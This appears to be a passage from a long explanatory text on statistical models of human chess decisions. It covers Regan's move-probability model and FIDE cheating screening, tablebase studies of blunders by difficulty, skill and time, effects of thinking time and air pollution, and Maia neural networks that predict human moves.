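If the 1600 player had the 2700 player's $c$ but kept the same $s$, the chance of the 100-centipawn mistake would halve to 2.2 percent. The chance of the 10-centipawn move would rise slightly, to 36.1 percent, because a higher $c$ only makes losses larger than $s$ less likely. With the original $c$ and the 2700 player's lower $s$, errors of every size would become rarer in this position. The chance of the 100-centipawn mistake would fall to 0.6 percent and that of the 10-centipawn move to 31.7 percent.

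The Boltzmann model cannot match all of the 1600 player's move probabilities with its single parameter. A $\beta$ of 5.8 per pawn gives the right odds between the two good moves, but makes the 100-centipawn mistake more than 20 times too rare. A $\beta$ of 2.5 gives the right probability for that mistake, but makes the 440-centipawn blunder about 60 times too rare and the 10-centipawn move too common. For the 2700 player, a $\beta$ of 7.6 gives almost the same probabilities as the power form, so in this position the extra parameter matters mainly for weaker players.

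The power form also makes the odds between two moves depend on the other moves available. If the 10-centipawn move were illegal, the ratio form would leave the odds between the remaining moves unchanged. In the power form, the 2700 player's chance of making the 100-centipawn mistake would rise from 0.04 percent to about 10 percent, which is hard to believe of a grandmaster. However, most positions offer many more moves than this example, and Regan and Haworth fitted the model to such positions.

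### Fitting the model to rated games

To find $s$ and $c$ for each rating level, Regan and Haworth collected tournament games in which both players were rated within 10 points of that level (2700, 2600, 2500 and so on), with slightly wider ranges for some of the lower levels. The games came from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, and only the latest period had enough games to cover levels down to 1600. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead.

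Regan and Haworth fitted the parameters $s$ and $c$ by percentiles. For any trial values, the model orders the moves from best to worst and gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability. If the values are right, the move played should fall in the first 30 percent of the interval in 30 percent of positions, and likewise for every other percentage. They had also tried maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed moves most probable, but it poorly predicted both the average loss and how often players found the best move.

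The fitted $c$ values rose roughly in a straight line with rating, so Regan and Haworth fixed them to that line and fitted $s$ again. The table shows four of the twelve levels for 2006–2009.

| Rating | s | c | Best move played, predicted / actual | Average scaled loss, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
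| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% / 46.1% | 0.110 / 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

The model overestimated how often players chose the best move at every level except 2700, but never by more than 1.5 percentage points. The parameters follow the ratings closely at the top and less closely lower down, where the model estimates that players rated 1800 are slightly more sensitive than players rated 1900.

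Regan and Haworth used the three periods to test the common belief that ratings have inflated. If ratings had inflated, a 2600 player from the 1970s would have been stronger than a 2600 player 30 years later, and would have a lower $s$. The fitted values for 2600 were 0.087, 0.087 and 0.089 in the three periods, and those for 2400 were 0.103, 0.103 and 0.100. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation. When Regan and colleagues converted the parameters to ratings, they estimated that the 2600 and 2500 players of the 1970s were 36 and 49 points stronger than their successors, while the 2400 and 2300 players were 25 and 16 points weaker. The error bars overlap in all four cases, so the data rule out large inflation but not a drift of a few dozen points.

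Rybka may have been too weak to evaluate the best players. Regan and Haworth estimated its rating at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, so Riis's objection to Crafty also applies here, at least for the top group. Later versions of Regan's model use much stronger engines, such as Stockfish 11.

### Intrinsic performance ratings

To allow for differences in difficulty, Regan and colleagues compare everyone on the same positions. They fit $s$ and $c$ to a player's moves, and then calculate how much a model player with those parameters would lose per move, on average, in a fixed set of games from the world championships of 2005 to 2007. A straight line converts this expected loss, $L$, into an intrinsic performance rating, or IPR:

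$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413\,L$$

The parameters for 2700-rated players in 2006–2009 give an expected loss of 0.0572, which corresponds to an IPR of about 2690. The estimates were 2422 for players rated 2400, 1909 for those rated 2000, and 1561 for those rated 1600. Regan and colleagues fitted the line only to ratings of 2200 and above, which may partly explain the larger errors below that.

The error bars show how much the average loss should vary by chance, calculated from the model's probabilities as if each move were an independent random draw. Real moves aren't independent, because players follow plans that last several moves. Early tests on random subsets of the data suggested that the true spread could be up to 1.4 times as large, so Regan and colleagues widen the error bars by that factor.

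Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, applied a slightly revised formula to the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012. The 21,397 moves gave an IPR of 2728, with a range of 2699 to 2756, compared with the players' average rating of 2730. This is a good test of the method because they had fitted the model only to tournament games, mostly by weaker players. Results for individual players are much less certain. Fischer's 680 moves in 1972 gave 2751, with a range of 2584 to 2919. Kramnik's 274 moves in the 2008 match, which he lost, gave 2534, with a range of 2246 to 2821, which includes the ratings of both ordinary masters and world champions.

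An IPR also corrects only for difficulty that can be detected from engine scores. In the August 2025 talk, Regan reports that players rated 2000 to 2200 at a senior team championship had an IPR of 2175 overall, but 1635 in positions where the model predicted less than half the usual loss and 2345 where it predicted more than twice the usual loss. The model therefore exaggerates how much the risk of error differs between positions. The players' IPR was 3235, higher than any human rating, for moves that took them at most ten seconds, and 1460 for moves that took five to ten minutes. People move quickly when the right move is obvious to them, and engine scores do not always show which moves are obvious.

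### Inferior moves and the third parameter

Like the Boltzmann model, the base model wrongly treats the engine's best move as the most probable one in every position, even for a beginner. On average, beginners do choose the best move most often. Regan (2019), in *Predicting Chess and Horses*, examined 6,082 positions from games between players rated 1000 to 1200, each with at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the best move 17.8 percent of the time, the second-best 13.2 percent and the tenth-best 3.0 percent. But this average can include many positions in which most players fall into the same trap.

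The model also gives equal probabilities to moves with equal scores, but people choose the one that the engine lists first more often than the others. Regan originally corrected for this by making each later move in a tie 0.58 times as likely as the one before it, and has since raised the factor to 0.616. Players can't see the engine's list, so something else must make the first move more attractive. Regan and Haworth suspected that it had scored higher earlier in the engine's search.

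The model predicts inferior moves less reliably than the best move. When Regan and Haworth chose $s$ and $c$ to reproduce the average loss and the share of best moves, the predicted frequencies of the second-best and lower moves were far off. Regan (2017), in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics*, gives an example from a position reached in 911 recorded games. The base model, fitted to players rated about 2050, gave a probability of 10.4 percent, or about 95 games, to a knight move that Stockfish ranked second, but nobody played it. The model gave only 7.5 percent to a rook move that 94 players chose, and 34.8 percent to the best move, which 683 chose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because this is a well-known opening position in which many players remember what to do.

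To predict inferior moves better, Regan added a third parameter, $h$, for "heave". The idea is that weaker players do not prefer weak moves as such, but are more easily attracted by moves that look good at first. An engine's scores at successive depths show which moves start well and later turn out badly. In the 2025 version, the term $(\delta_i/s)^c$ becomes

$$\left(\frac{\delta_i - h\rho_i}{s}\right)^c$$

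where $\rho_i$ stands for how much better the move looked at shallow depths. A large enough $h\rho_i$ makes the term negative, and the inferior move then becomes more probable than the best one.

At first, Regan let the fitting procedure choose $h$ freely. On 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, the predicted frequencies of the best, second-best and lower-ranked moves matched the real ones 5 to 10 times as closely as before. But the predictions for single positions were absurd. The model gave a probability of practically zero to the rook move that 94 people had played. In another game, it gave a probability of less than 1 in 5,000 to a move that was tied for best and that the player chose.

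Regan compares this to timing 200 runners with a box of stopped watches. If the frozen times happen to have the same distribution as the runners' real times, the overall results will look excellent, although no watch has measured anything. Similarly, the model had put almost all the probability on a few moves in each position, and its errors cancelled out over the whole set.

Regan solved this by keeping $h$ within tight limits. The resulting model, announced in 2019, predicts an inferior move as the most likely one in 10 to 20 percent of positions. In positions with many good moves, its top prediction matched the move played 20.0 percent of the time for players rated 1000 to 1200, up from 17.8 percent with the base model, and 34.6 percent of the time for players rated 2600 to 2800, up from 30.9 percent. Over all positions, the gain is only one or two percentage points. Predictors based on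 neural networks address the same problem using far more information about the position.

By August 2025, Regan had trained the three parameters on slow games played in person from 2010 to 2019, in steps of 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825. He was retraining the model for ratings from 1400 to 2825 because FIDE had changed its rating scale. He noted that the relationship between parameters and rating was particularly noisy below 1250 and above 2575.

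### Screening for engine use

A player who secretly consults an engine will choose engines' preferred moves more often than expected for their rating. According to FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), Regan's was the only statistical method the federation had approved for detecting this as of November 2024. It compares three quantities with the model's predictions: how often the player chose the engine's first move, how often they chose any move tied for best, and their average scaled loss. It converts each difference to a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the expected value) and combines the three scores.

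For agreement with the engine's first move, the calculation is

$$z = \frac{\text{matches} - \sum_t p_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted chance of a match on move $t$. A player rated about 2100 should match Stockfish on about 50 moves out of 100. If every move has a chance of 0.5, the standard deviation is 5, and 65 matches give a z-score of 3. If half the moves have a chance of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the expected number is still 50, but the standard deviation is only 3 and the z-score is 5. The details of the positions therefore matter a great deal. Regan and colleagues also suggest widening the standard deviation by a factor of 1.15, because consecutive moves are not independent.

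The full calculation takes hours per game, so arbiters start with a faster screening test that compares players with broad averages for their rating. Regan (2025) says in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that only the full test is suitable for judging a player. The full test often clears players with high screening scores by showing that the best moves in their positions were unusually obvious.

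Some honest players will get extreme z-scores by luck. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. A z-score of 4 or more happens by chance in about one in 30,000 results, so about three honest players a year should reach it. In 2023, Regan's screening gave a player rated in the 1400s the equivalent of a z-score of 5, although that player scored only 4 points out of 9.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about 1 in 10,000 players cheats in person, and that the rate online is above 1 percent. A million in-person players would then include 100 cheaters, and about 31 of the honest players would have a z-score above 4. Even if every cheater scored that high, nearly a quarter of the players above 4 would be honest. With a cheating rate of 1 percent, that share would be about 0.3 percent.

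FIDE therefore sets a higher threshold for games in person (5.00, which chance alone produces about once in 3.5 million cases) than for games online (4.25, about once in 100,000). If a player scores above the threshold, FIDE presumes that they cheated, and they have to show otherwise. If there is other evidence, such as video, a score of 2.50 is enough to support it.

Accuracy scores and performance ratings are unreliable as proof of misconduct, according to the experts, including Regan, whom FIDE's Fair Play Commission consulted in *Case no. 12/2025* (2026). The case concerned statistics that Kramnik had published about other players while raising suspicions of online cheating. Regan's own analysis found no evidence of cheating in the online games of two of those players, Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky. Kramnik said he had asked for investigations and accused nobody. The judges thought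 highly of the experts' report but ruled that it could not definitively prove Kramnik's method unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it.

In September 2022, Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis, withdrew and hinted that Niemann had cheated. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no evidence of cheating there or in Niemann's other in-person tournaments of the previous three years. Regan had analysed the St. Louis games and 13 of those tournaments, and found nothing unusual.

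Niemann had admitted to some cheating online as a teenager. Chess.com, which later had a legal dispute with him, said he had probably cheated in more than 100 games, while Regan's analysis found 32 to 55. Both figures come from TarjeiJS's news report *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, which Chess.com itself published.

According to the decision quoted in the same report, Regan acknowledges that his method cannot catch someone who cheats on one move per game. He roughly estimates that a cheater would need help on three moves per game, over six to nine rounds, to face a fair risk of detection. Help on one move per game is hard to distinguish from chance. Nine games with 30 analysed moves each give 270 moves, and if the player normally matches the engine 55 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 8 matches. One engine move per game adds at most nine matches, or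 about one standard deviation. Three per game add at most 27, or a little over three standard deviations, which is enough to support other evidence but well short of 5.00. One move can decide a game between grandmasters, and according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, the commission agreed that statistics would be very unlikely to detect help on a single move.

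## Errors in solved endgames, by difficulty, skill and time

Regan's model and the average-loss measures depend on an engine's scores, so some of the errors they count may be the engine's own. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only positions with at most six pieces, kings and pawns included, where a tablebase gives the exact minimax value. They define a blunder as any move that worsens this value for the player who makes it.

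### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a tablebase, a program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move, then makes repeated passes through the unmarked positions. It marks a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. The first pass finds the positions one ply from checkmate, and each later pass uses the new marks to find positions further away. When a pass adds no new marks, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force checkmate. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so programmers solve the smaller endings first.

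The values in a tablebase follow from the rules of chess, so any two correct tablebases agree on which moves are blunders. An engine's scores are estimates, so two versions of the same engine may disagree about which moves are blunders. The rules allowing draws by repetition, or after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, complicate this slightly, but Anderson and colleagues considered the effect on their results negligible.

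They took their positions from about 200 million games on the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded lost positions, in which a blunder is impossible, leaving 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones. Most of the amateur games were very fast, and they concentrated on those in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

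### Blunder potential

If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

$$\beta_P = \frac{b}{n}$$

The blunder potential is the chance that someone who moved at random would blunder. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model. In the running example of four legal moves, if only the 440-centipawn move loses by force, the blunder potential is 0.25.

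Positions with only one possible blunder or only one correct move were especially common. Players blundered more often the more wrong moves there were. This held even in positions with only one correct move, which might have been easy because a lone correct move can be obvious, as when there is only one way to recapture a piece.

Players do much better than random choice, and Anderson and colleagues found that a very simple model describes roughly how much better. It assumes that a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given blunder. The correct moves then have a total weight of $c(n-b)$ and the blunders a total weight of $b$, so the blunder rate is

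$$r = \frac{b}{c(n-b)+b} = \frac{\beta_P}{c-(c-1)\beta_P}$$

The best-fitting $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The table shows the blunder rates that these values give.

| Blunder potential (random choice) | Amateurs, c = 15 | Top players, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

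This is a Boltzmann model with only two values, one for all correct moves and one for all blunders. It doesn't distinguish a blunder that turns a win into a draw from one that turns a win into a loss. It also treats all correct moves alike, so in the running example the 100-centipawn move is as likely as the best one.

Difficulty and skill are easier to compare if the formula gives the odds of a blunder:

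$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\beta_P}{1-\beta_P}$$

Raising the blunder potential from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of a blunder by 9. Replacing the amateurs with top players divides those odds by about 6.7, so a top player at a blunder potential of 0.87 blunders as often as an amateur at 0.5. Some of that difference is probably due to thinking time, because tournament games usually allow far more than three minutes.

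The recorded blunder rates show the same pattern without the formula. Amateurs at every rating from 1200 to 1800 blundered less often than the highest-rated of them did in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

### Predicting the next blunder

Anderson and colleagues then tested how well difficulty, skill and time predict whether a player will blunder on a particular move. They took the amateurs' 320,000 most frequent positions, which accounted for 6.6 million decisions, and discarded correct moves until blunders made up half of the remaining 600,000 decisions. On this balanced set, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.50.

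Blunder potential alone gave an accuracy of 0.73, and all the measures of difficulty together gave 0.75. The two players' ratings gave 0.55, and the time left on the clock gave 0.53. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not raise the accuracy above 0.75. For the top players, whose games had no clock records, the measures of difficulty alone gave 0.77.

Some of the measures of difficulty covered one more ply, counting how many of the opponent's replies would be blunders. If most replies to a losing move throw away the advantage it gave the opponent, the move is hard to punish, which may also make it hard to recognise as a mistake. These measures were most useful for comparing positions with the same numbers of legal moves and blunders. For those positions, they gave an average accuracy of 0.70, and adding ratings and time raised it only to 0.71.

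In positions with only one correct move, players blundered more often if the wrong moves were hard to punish, as expected. But they blundered less often if a position had only one possible blunder and it was hard to punish, which Anderson and colleagues could not explain.

They also gave chess players the task as an online quiz. Each question showed two positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69 percent of the time, while the model was right 79 percent of the time. The model did better than its usual 0.75 because choosing between two cases is easier than judging one. The participants could see the whole board, whereas the model relied mainly on the blunder potential. But that number comes from a tablebase, so the model was given exactly how many moves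 were wrong, while the participants had to work it out.

### When stronger players blunder more

Because six-piece positions are simple, some of them occurred thousands of times in the amateur games. After grouping mirror-image positions, Anderson and colleagues could compare how players of different ratings handled the same position. In many of the most frequent positions, stronger players blundered less. In several, the blunder rate was about the same at every rating, and in several others it rose with rating. Anderson and colleagues call the positions in this last group skill-anomalous.

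Deliberate theoretical mistakes, which a strong player might make to set the opponent a problem, cannot explain the skill-anomalous positions that Anderson and colleagues present. In each of them the player to move has a forced win and cannot do worse than draw, so there is nothing to gain from giving up the win. The stronger players might have relied on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions, or they might have had less time left, since the comparison did not control for time. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

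These positions are a problem for any model that represents skill as a single reliability parameter. In the two-value model, a higher $c$ lowers the blunder rate in every position, and a higher $\beta$ does the same in the Boltzmann model. A learning system that gave more weight to higher-rated demonstrators would usually copy better moves, but in a skill-anomalous position it would copy worse ones.

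### How far difficulty outweighs skill

Anderson and colleagues' main result is that a player's rating seems to matter less than the position on the board. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it better. How far this holds depends on what one wants to predict.

Balancing the data makes blunders look much more predictable than they are. The balanced set contained about 300,000 blunders from 6.6 million decisions, so the real blunder rate was about 4.5 percent, and always predicting a correct move would be right about 95 percent of the time. If a predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 were equally good at recognising blunders and correct moves, then in 1,000 ordinary decisions it would flag 34 of the 45 blunders but also 239 correct moves, so only about one flagged move in eight would be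 a blunder. For a predictor based on ratings, with an accuracy of 0.55, it would be about one in 18. Difficulty's advantage over skill therefore doesn't come from balancing, but neither predictor can identify a particular move as a blunder with any confidence.

Accuracy in predicting errors on single moves is also a harsh measure of how much skill matters. *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2023) used Stockfish to identify serious errors in whole games, excluding the first 14 moves. Club players with an average rating of 1685 made serious errors on 8 percent of their moves, and players in Germany's top league, with an average rating of 2470, did so on 3 percent. (The labels take the player's rating into account, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.) Suppose we pool equal numbers of moves from the two groups, then sample the pool so that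 half the moves are serious errors. If we know only which group each player belongs to, the best rule is to predict a serious error on every club player's move and no serious error on every league player's move. That rule would be right only 62 percent of the time, despite a gap of nearly 800 rating points.

The same gap has a much larger effect over a whole game. If a player makes 25 such decisions and the errors are independent, a club player would finish without a serious error in 12 percent of games and a league player in 47 percent. The Elo formula gives a player rated 1800 an average score of 0.97 against one rated 1200, although Anderson and colleagues could barely tell such players apart by whether they blundered on a given move. They cite a similar finding by the psychologist Robert Abelson, that a baseball player's batting average explains very little of what happens in a single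 turn at bat. Averaging over many moves makes the difference clearer. Among the club players that Künn and colleagues studied, the correlation between rating and the share of moves that were serious errors was about −0.6.

The restriction to endgames may also favour difficulty as a predictor of blunders. A variable must vary widely to predict much, and the common six-piece positions range from those with a single blunder to those with a single correct move. By the formula, the odds of a blunder are 81 times as high at a blunder potential of 0.9 as at 0.1. The amateurs' ratings covered a much narrower range of ability, mostly between 1200 and 1800. Nobody knows whether difficulty varies as much in the middle of the game, because only a tablebase can count the blunders exactly. Skill also affects which positions players reach. A strong player may avoid dangerous positions or steer opponents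 into them, and comparing moves within the same position does not measure this.

When Anderson and colleagues held difficulty completely constant, skill became more useful for predicting blunders. They took the 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each and balanced the data within every position. Predictions from the player's rating then had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.54 from the players' remaining times and 0.63 from rating and times together. These positions may not be typical, since they are the ones in which people blundered most often.

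The difficulty of a position therefore predicts where the next blunder will happen better than the player's rating does, though rating is the better predictor of who will blunder more over many decisions. This makes ratings useful for choosing demonstrators, and difficulty useful for deciding which of their moves to check first. Much the same may hold for raters, whose comparisons also vary in difficulty.

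### Why slow moves are worse

In the three-minute games, the amateurs' blunder rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero but barely changed when they had more than about ten seconds left. Stronger players gained relatively more from extra time. Even so, players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8.

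Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, whatever the blunder potential or the time left on the clock. This was true even when players faced the same position.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found the same among professionals. They analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 in-person games between players rated at least 2500. The games were classical (at least two hours per player), rapid (usually 15 minutes) or blitz (usually three minutes). They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and checked whether each later move was Stockfish 17's first choice. They compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game.

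Sunde and colleagues also controlled for the time left, the number of positions Stockfish had to search to reach a fixed depth, and the gap between the best move and the second-best. With these controls, players were 1.8 percentage points less likely to find the best move for each extra minute they spent thinking in classical games. The drop was 10.8 points in rapid games and 55 in blitz, or nearly one point per second. A minute is a much larger part of a blitz game, and the decline was steady and similar in all three formats when they divided each format's moves into ten equal groups from fastest to slowest. Players made slightly better moves when they had more time left.

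LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university in Munich, has the subtitle "The faster the better" and quotes Sunde as saying that "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions." This describes the data correctly but would be bad advice, because players decide how long to think. They tend to stop once they have found a move they trust, so they mostly think for a long time when no good move has come to mind.

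Suppose a player finds the best move in easy positions 90 percent of the time after one minute. In hard positions, the player finds it 40 percent of the time after one minute and 60 percent after five. A sensible player would spend one minute on each easy position and five on each hard one. In the records, quick moves would then be right 90 percent of the time and slow moves only 60 percent. But moving after one minute in the hard positions would lower accuracy there from 60 to 40 percent.

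Sunde and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Their adjustments account for how hard a position is for an engine, but not for how hard it seems to the player. That would also explain why the pattern holds within a single position, because one player may recognise it at once while another has to work it out. The explanation is an inference, since they cannot observe how hard a player finds a position.

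Other studies support this. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) measured how much better Stockfish's moves were when it searched deeply instead of shallowly. In more than 12 million online games, players spent longer on positions where deeper search helped more, and this tendency was greater among stronger players.

When somebody else limits the thinking time, the relationship reverses, and players make larger errors when they have less time. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of 20 grandmasters in slow and blitz tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999. They matched the games so that each player faced the same opponents in both. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns with about three minutes per move and 0.38 pawns with about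 7.5 seconds, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches in which each player had to make 40 moves in 150 minutes. Between moves 21 and 45, moves that took less than a minute generally had a lower average loss than slower ones. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, when many players had to hurry. They describe an earlier experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. The moves the players finally chose were better than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The neural predictor in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), which receives the clock as an input, also blundered less on the same boards when that input indicated plenty of time.

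A system that learns from people could therefore treat a long pause as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This does not mean that hurrying people would improve their answers.

### Bad air at a chess tournament

Players choose how long to think, but they can't control the air in the playing hall. Künn and colleagues used this to test whether air pollution causes errors. They placed sensors in a church community hall in a German city, where a club held a tournament each spring from 2017 to 2019. Each tournament had seven rounds, all on Monday evenings, so the same people played in the same room at the same time of day while the air varied from week to week. Excluding openings, the 121 players made nearly 30,000 moves in 609 games.

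The sensors measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can enter the lungs and bloodstream. Concentrations averaged 27 micrograms per cubic metre and ranged from 14 to 70. Künn and colleagues compared each player's moves on cleaner and more polluted evenings, allowing for temperature, humidity, noise, carbon dioxide, the opponent's relative strength, the round and the move number. An extra 10 micrograms raised the chance of a serious error by 2.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the 8 percent base rate. By their estimate, an increase of one standard deviation (13 micrograms) harmed play as much as a loss of about 220 rating points. A player's reliability can therefore change considerably between evenings while the rating stays the same.

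The effect was largest when time was short. Players had about 110 minutes for their first 40 moves, and between moves 31 and 40 the same increase in pollution raised the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, from a base of 11.3 percent. In that phase, pollution harmed players facing a stronger opponent but had no detectable effect on those facing a weaker one.

The study includes many moves but only 21 evenings to compare, because everyone in the hall breathed the same air. Anything else that differed on the polluted evenings could therefore distort the result. Künn and colleagues used a statistical method suited to so few evenings and ran several checks. Traffic jams before the games did not explain the effect, and readings from a nearby outdoor station gave similar results. The link with errors was strongest for pollution at the time of play and disappeared for readings more than a day away.

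They then repeated the analysis on 102,755 moves from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019, with games in 26 cities and pollution data from outdoor stations. Errors again increased with pollution, particularly before the deadline at move 40. The pattern held when they used only the changes in pollution caused by shifts in wind direction, which are unlikely to affect chess players in any other way.

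## Predicting the move a person will play with Maia

Regan's model derives a probability for every legal move from an engine's scores. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg instead trained neural networks, which they called Maia, to predict a player's next move directly from the board, using only records of the moves that players of a given rating had made. This approach needs no definition of a good move and doesn't assume that the best move is the most probable, so a network can learn that most players at some level fall for the same trap.

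### Nine test sets

Move-matching accuracy is how often a model's most probable move is the one the person played. To measure it at different skill levels, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took Lichess games from December 2019 in which both players were in the same 100-point rating band. They made nine test sets, one for each band from 1100 to 1900, with 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions in each. They left out games with a minute or less per player, the first ten plies of every game, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

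A good model should correctly predict many of the moves people play. A model meant for players rated 1300 should also be most accurate for those players, and gradually less accurate for weaker and stronger ones. Players of different strengths often choose different moves, so no single set of predictions can fit everybody.

Players within a rating band vary in strength more than their ratings suggest, because the bands combine blitz, rapid and slower games, which Lichess rates separately. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that a rapid rating of 1800 represents significantly weaker play than a blitz rating of 1800. Combining them probably blurs the differences between neighbouring bands.

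### Weakened engines

Chess sites usually give weaker players a fair computer opponent by limiting how deeply an engine searches. Such an engine may win about as often as a player rated 1300 without playing the same moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to depths of 1 to 15 plies. The versions matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves, and each matched the strongest players' moves most often. The strongest version was usually the best at predicting even a weak player's moves.

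The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Commentators had described AlphaZero's style as more human than that of older engines. Leela combines a neural network with a search, and the researchers created weaker versions by using networks from earlier in its training. The best version reached 46 percent accuracy, but no version was much more accurate at one skill level than at another. The table shows the rating band each model matched best. Leela's version numbers come from an internal scale and are not comparable to Lichess ratings.

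| Model | Band matched best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Guid and Bratko's formula for an imperfect judge helps to explain why weakening an engine makes it a worse predictor. Suppose a person finds the best move in 40 percent of positions and otherwise picks one of ten inferior moves at random. A perfect engine matches this person 40 percent of the time. If we weaken the engine until it also finds the best move only 40 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the person's, it matches

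$$0.4 \times 0.4 + \frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{10} = 0.196$$

or about 20 percent. The engine is now as accurate as the person, but it makes different mistakes and no longer matches many of the person's good moves.

The real engines matched more human moves than the formula gave. Stockfish at depth 5 chose the same move as at depth 15 in 47 percent of positions. The formula gave it a match rate of about 22 percent with players rated 1900, but the actual rate was 35 percent. Many positions have several reasonable moves, and a shallow engine and a person often choose from the same few. Stockfish matched more moves at depth 1 than at depth 5, which the formula doesn't explain.

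Stockfish also has a skill setting that does not change the search depth. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), it makes the engine choose inferior moves some of the time, and the lowest level plays at roughly 1320 Elo. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not test this setting, but random errors are close to the case in the formula, so there is little reason to expect the setting to predict weak players' moves well.

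Weakened engines also differ from people in style. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared rapid games played by people with games played between copies of Stockfish limited to search depths of 1 to 5. At the same estimated rating, the engines kept more tension on the board, while people tended to simplify. However, the estimated ratings of such shallow engines are very uncertain.

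### Training on human games

Maia uses the same type of neural network as AlphaZero. It takes the current position and the previous 12 plies as input, and its main output is a probability for each move. Training adjusts the network to make the move the person played more probable. Over millions of examples, the network predicts best when the probability it gives each move roughly matches how often people choose that move in similar positions.

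McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine Maia networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength with that many games of self-play. Maia predicts the legal move it gives the highest probability, without searching any continuations.

In all nine bands, every Maia model matched more moves than every version of Stockfish and Leela. The Maia models' accuracy ranged from 46 percent, when Maia 1900 predicted players rated 1100, to 53 percent. Each model's accuracy peaked near its own band, usually one band higher. This upward shift may occur because stronger players choose good moves more often, and good moves are easier to predict.

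Tang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on about 107,000 positions, grouped into three broader levels of skill.

| Model | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |

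For players rated up to 1600, most of Maia's advantage comes from training on human games rather than from matching the players' rating. Maia 1900, trained on much stronger players, predicts their moves 8 percentage points more accurately than the best engine, and switching to Maia 1100 adds only 3 more. Matching the rating matters more above 2000, where Maia 1100 predicts moves less accurately than the engine Leela.

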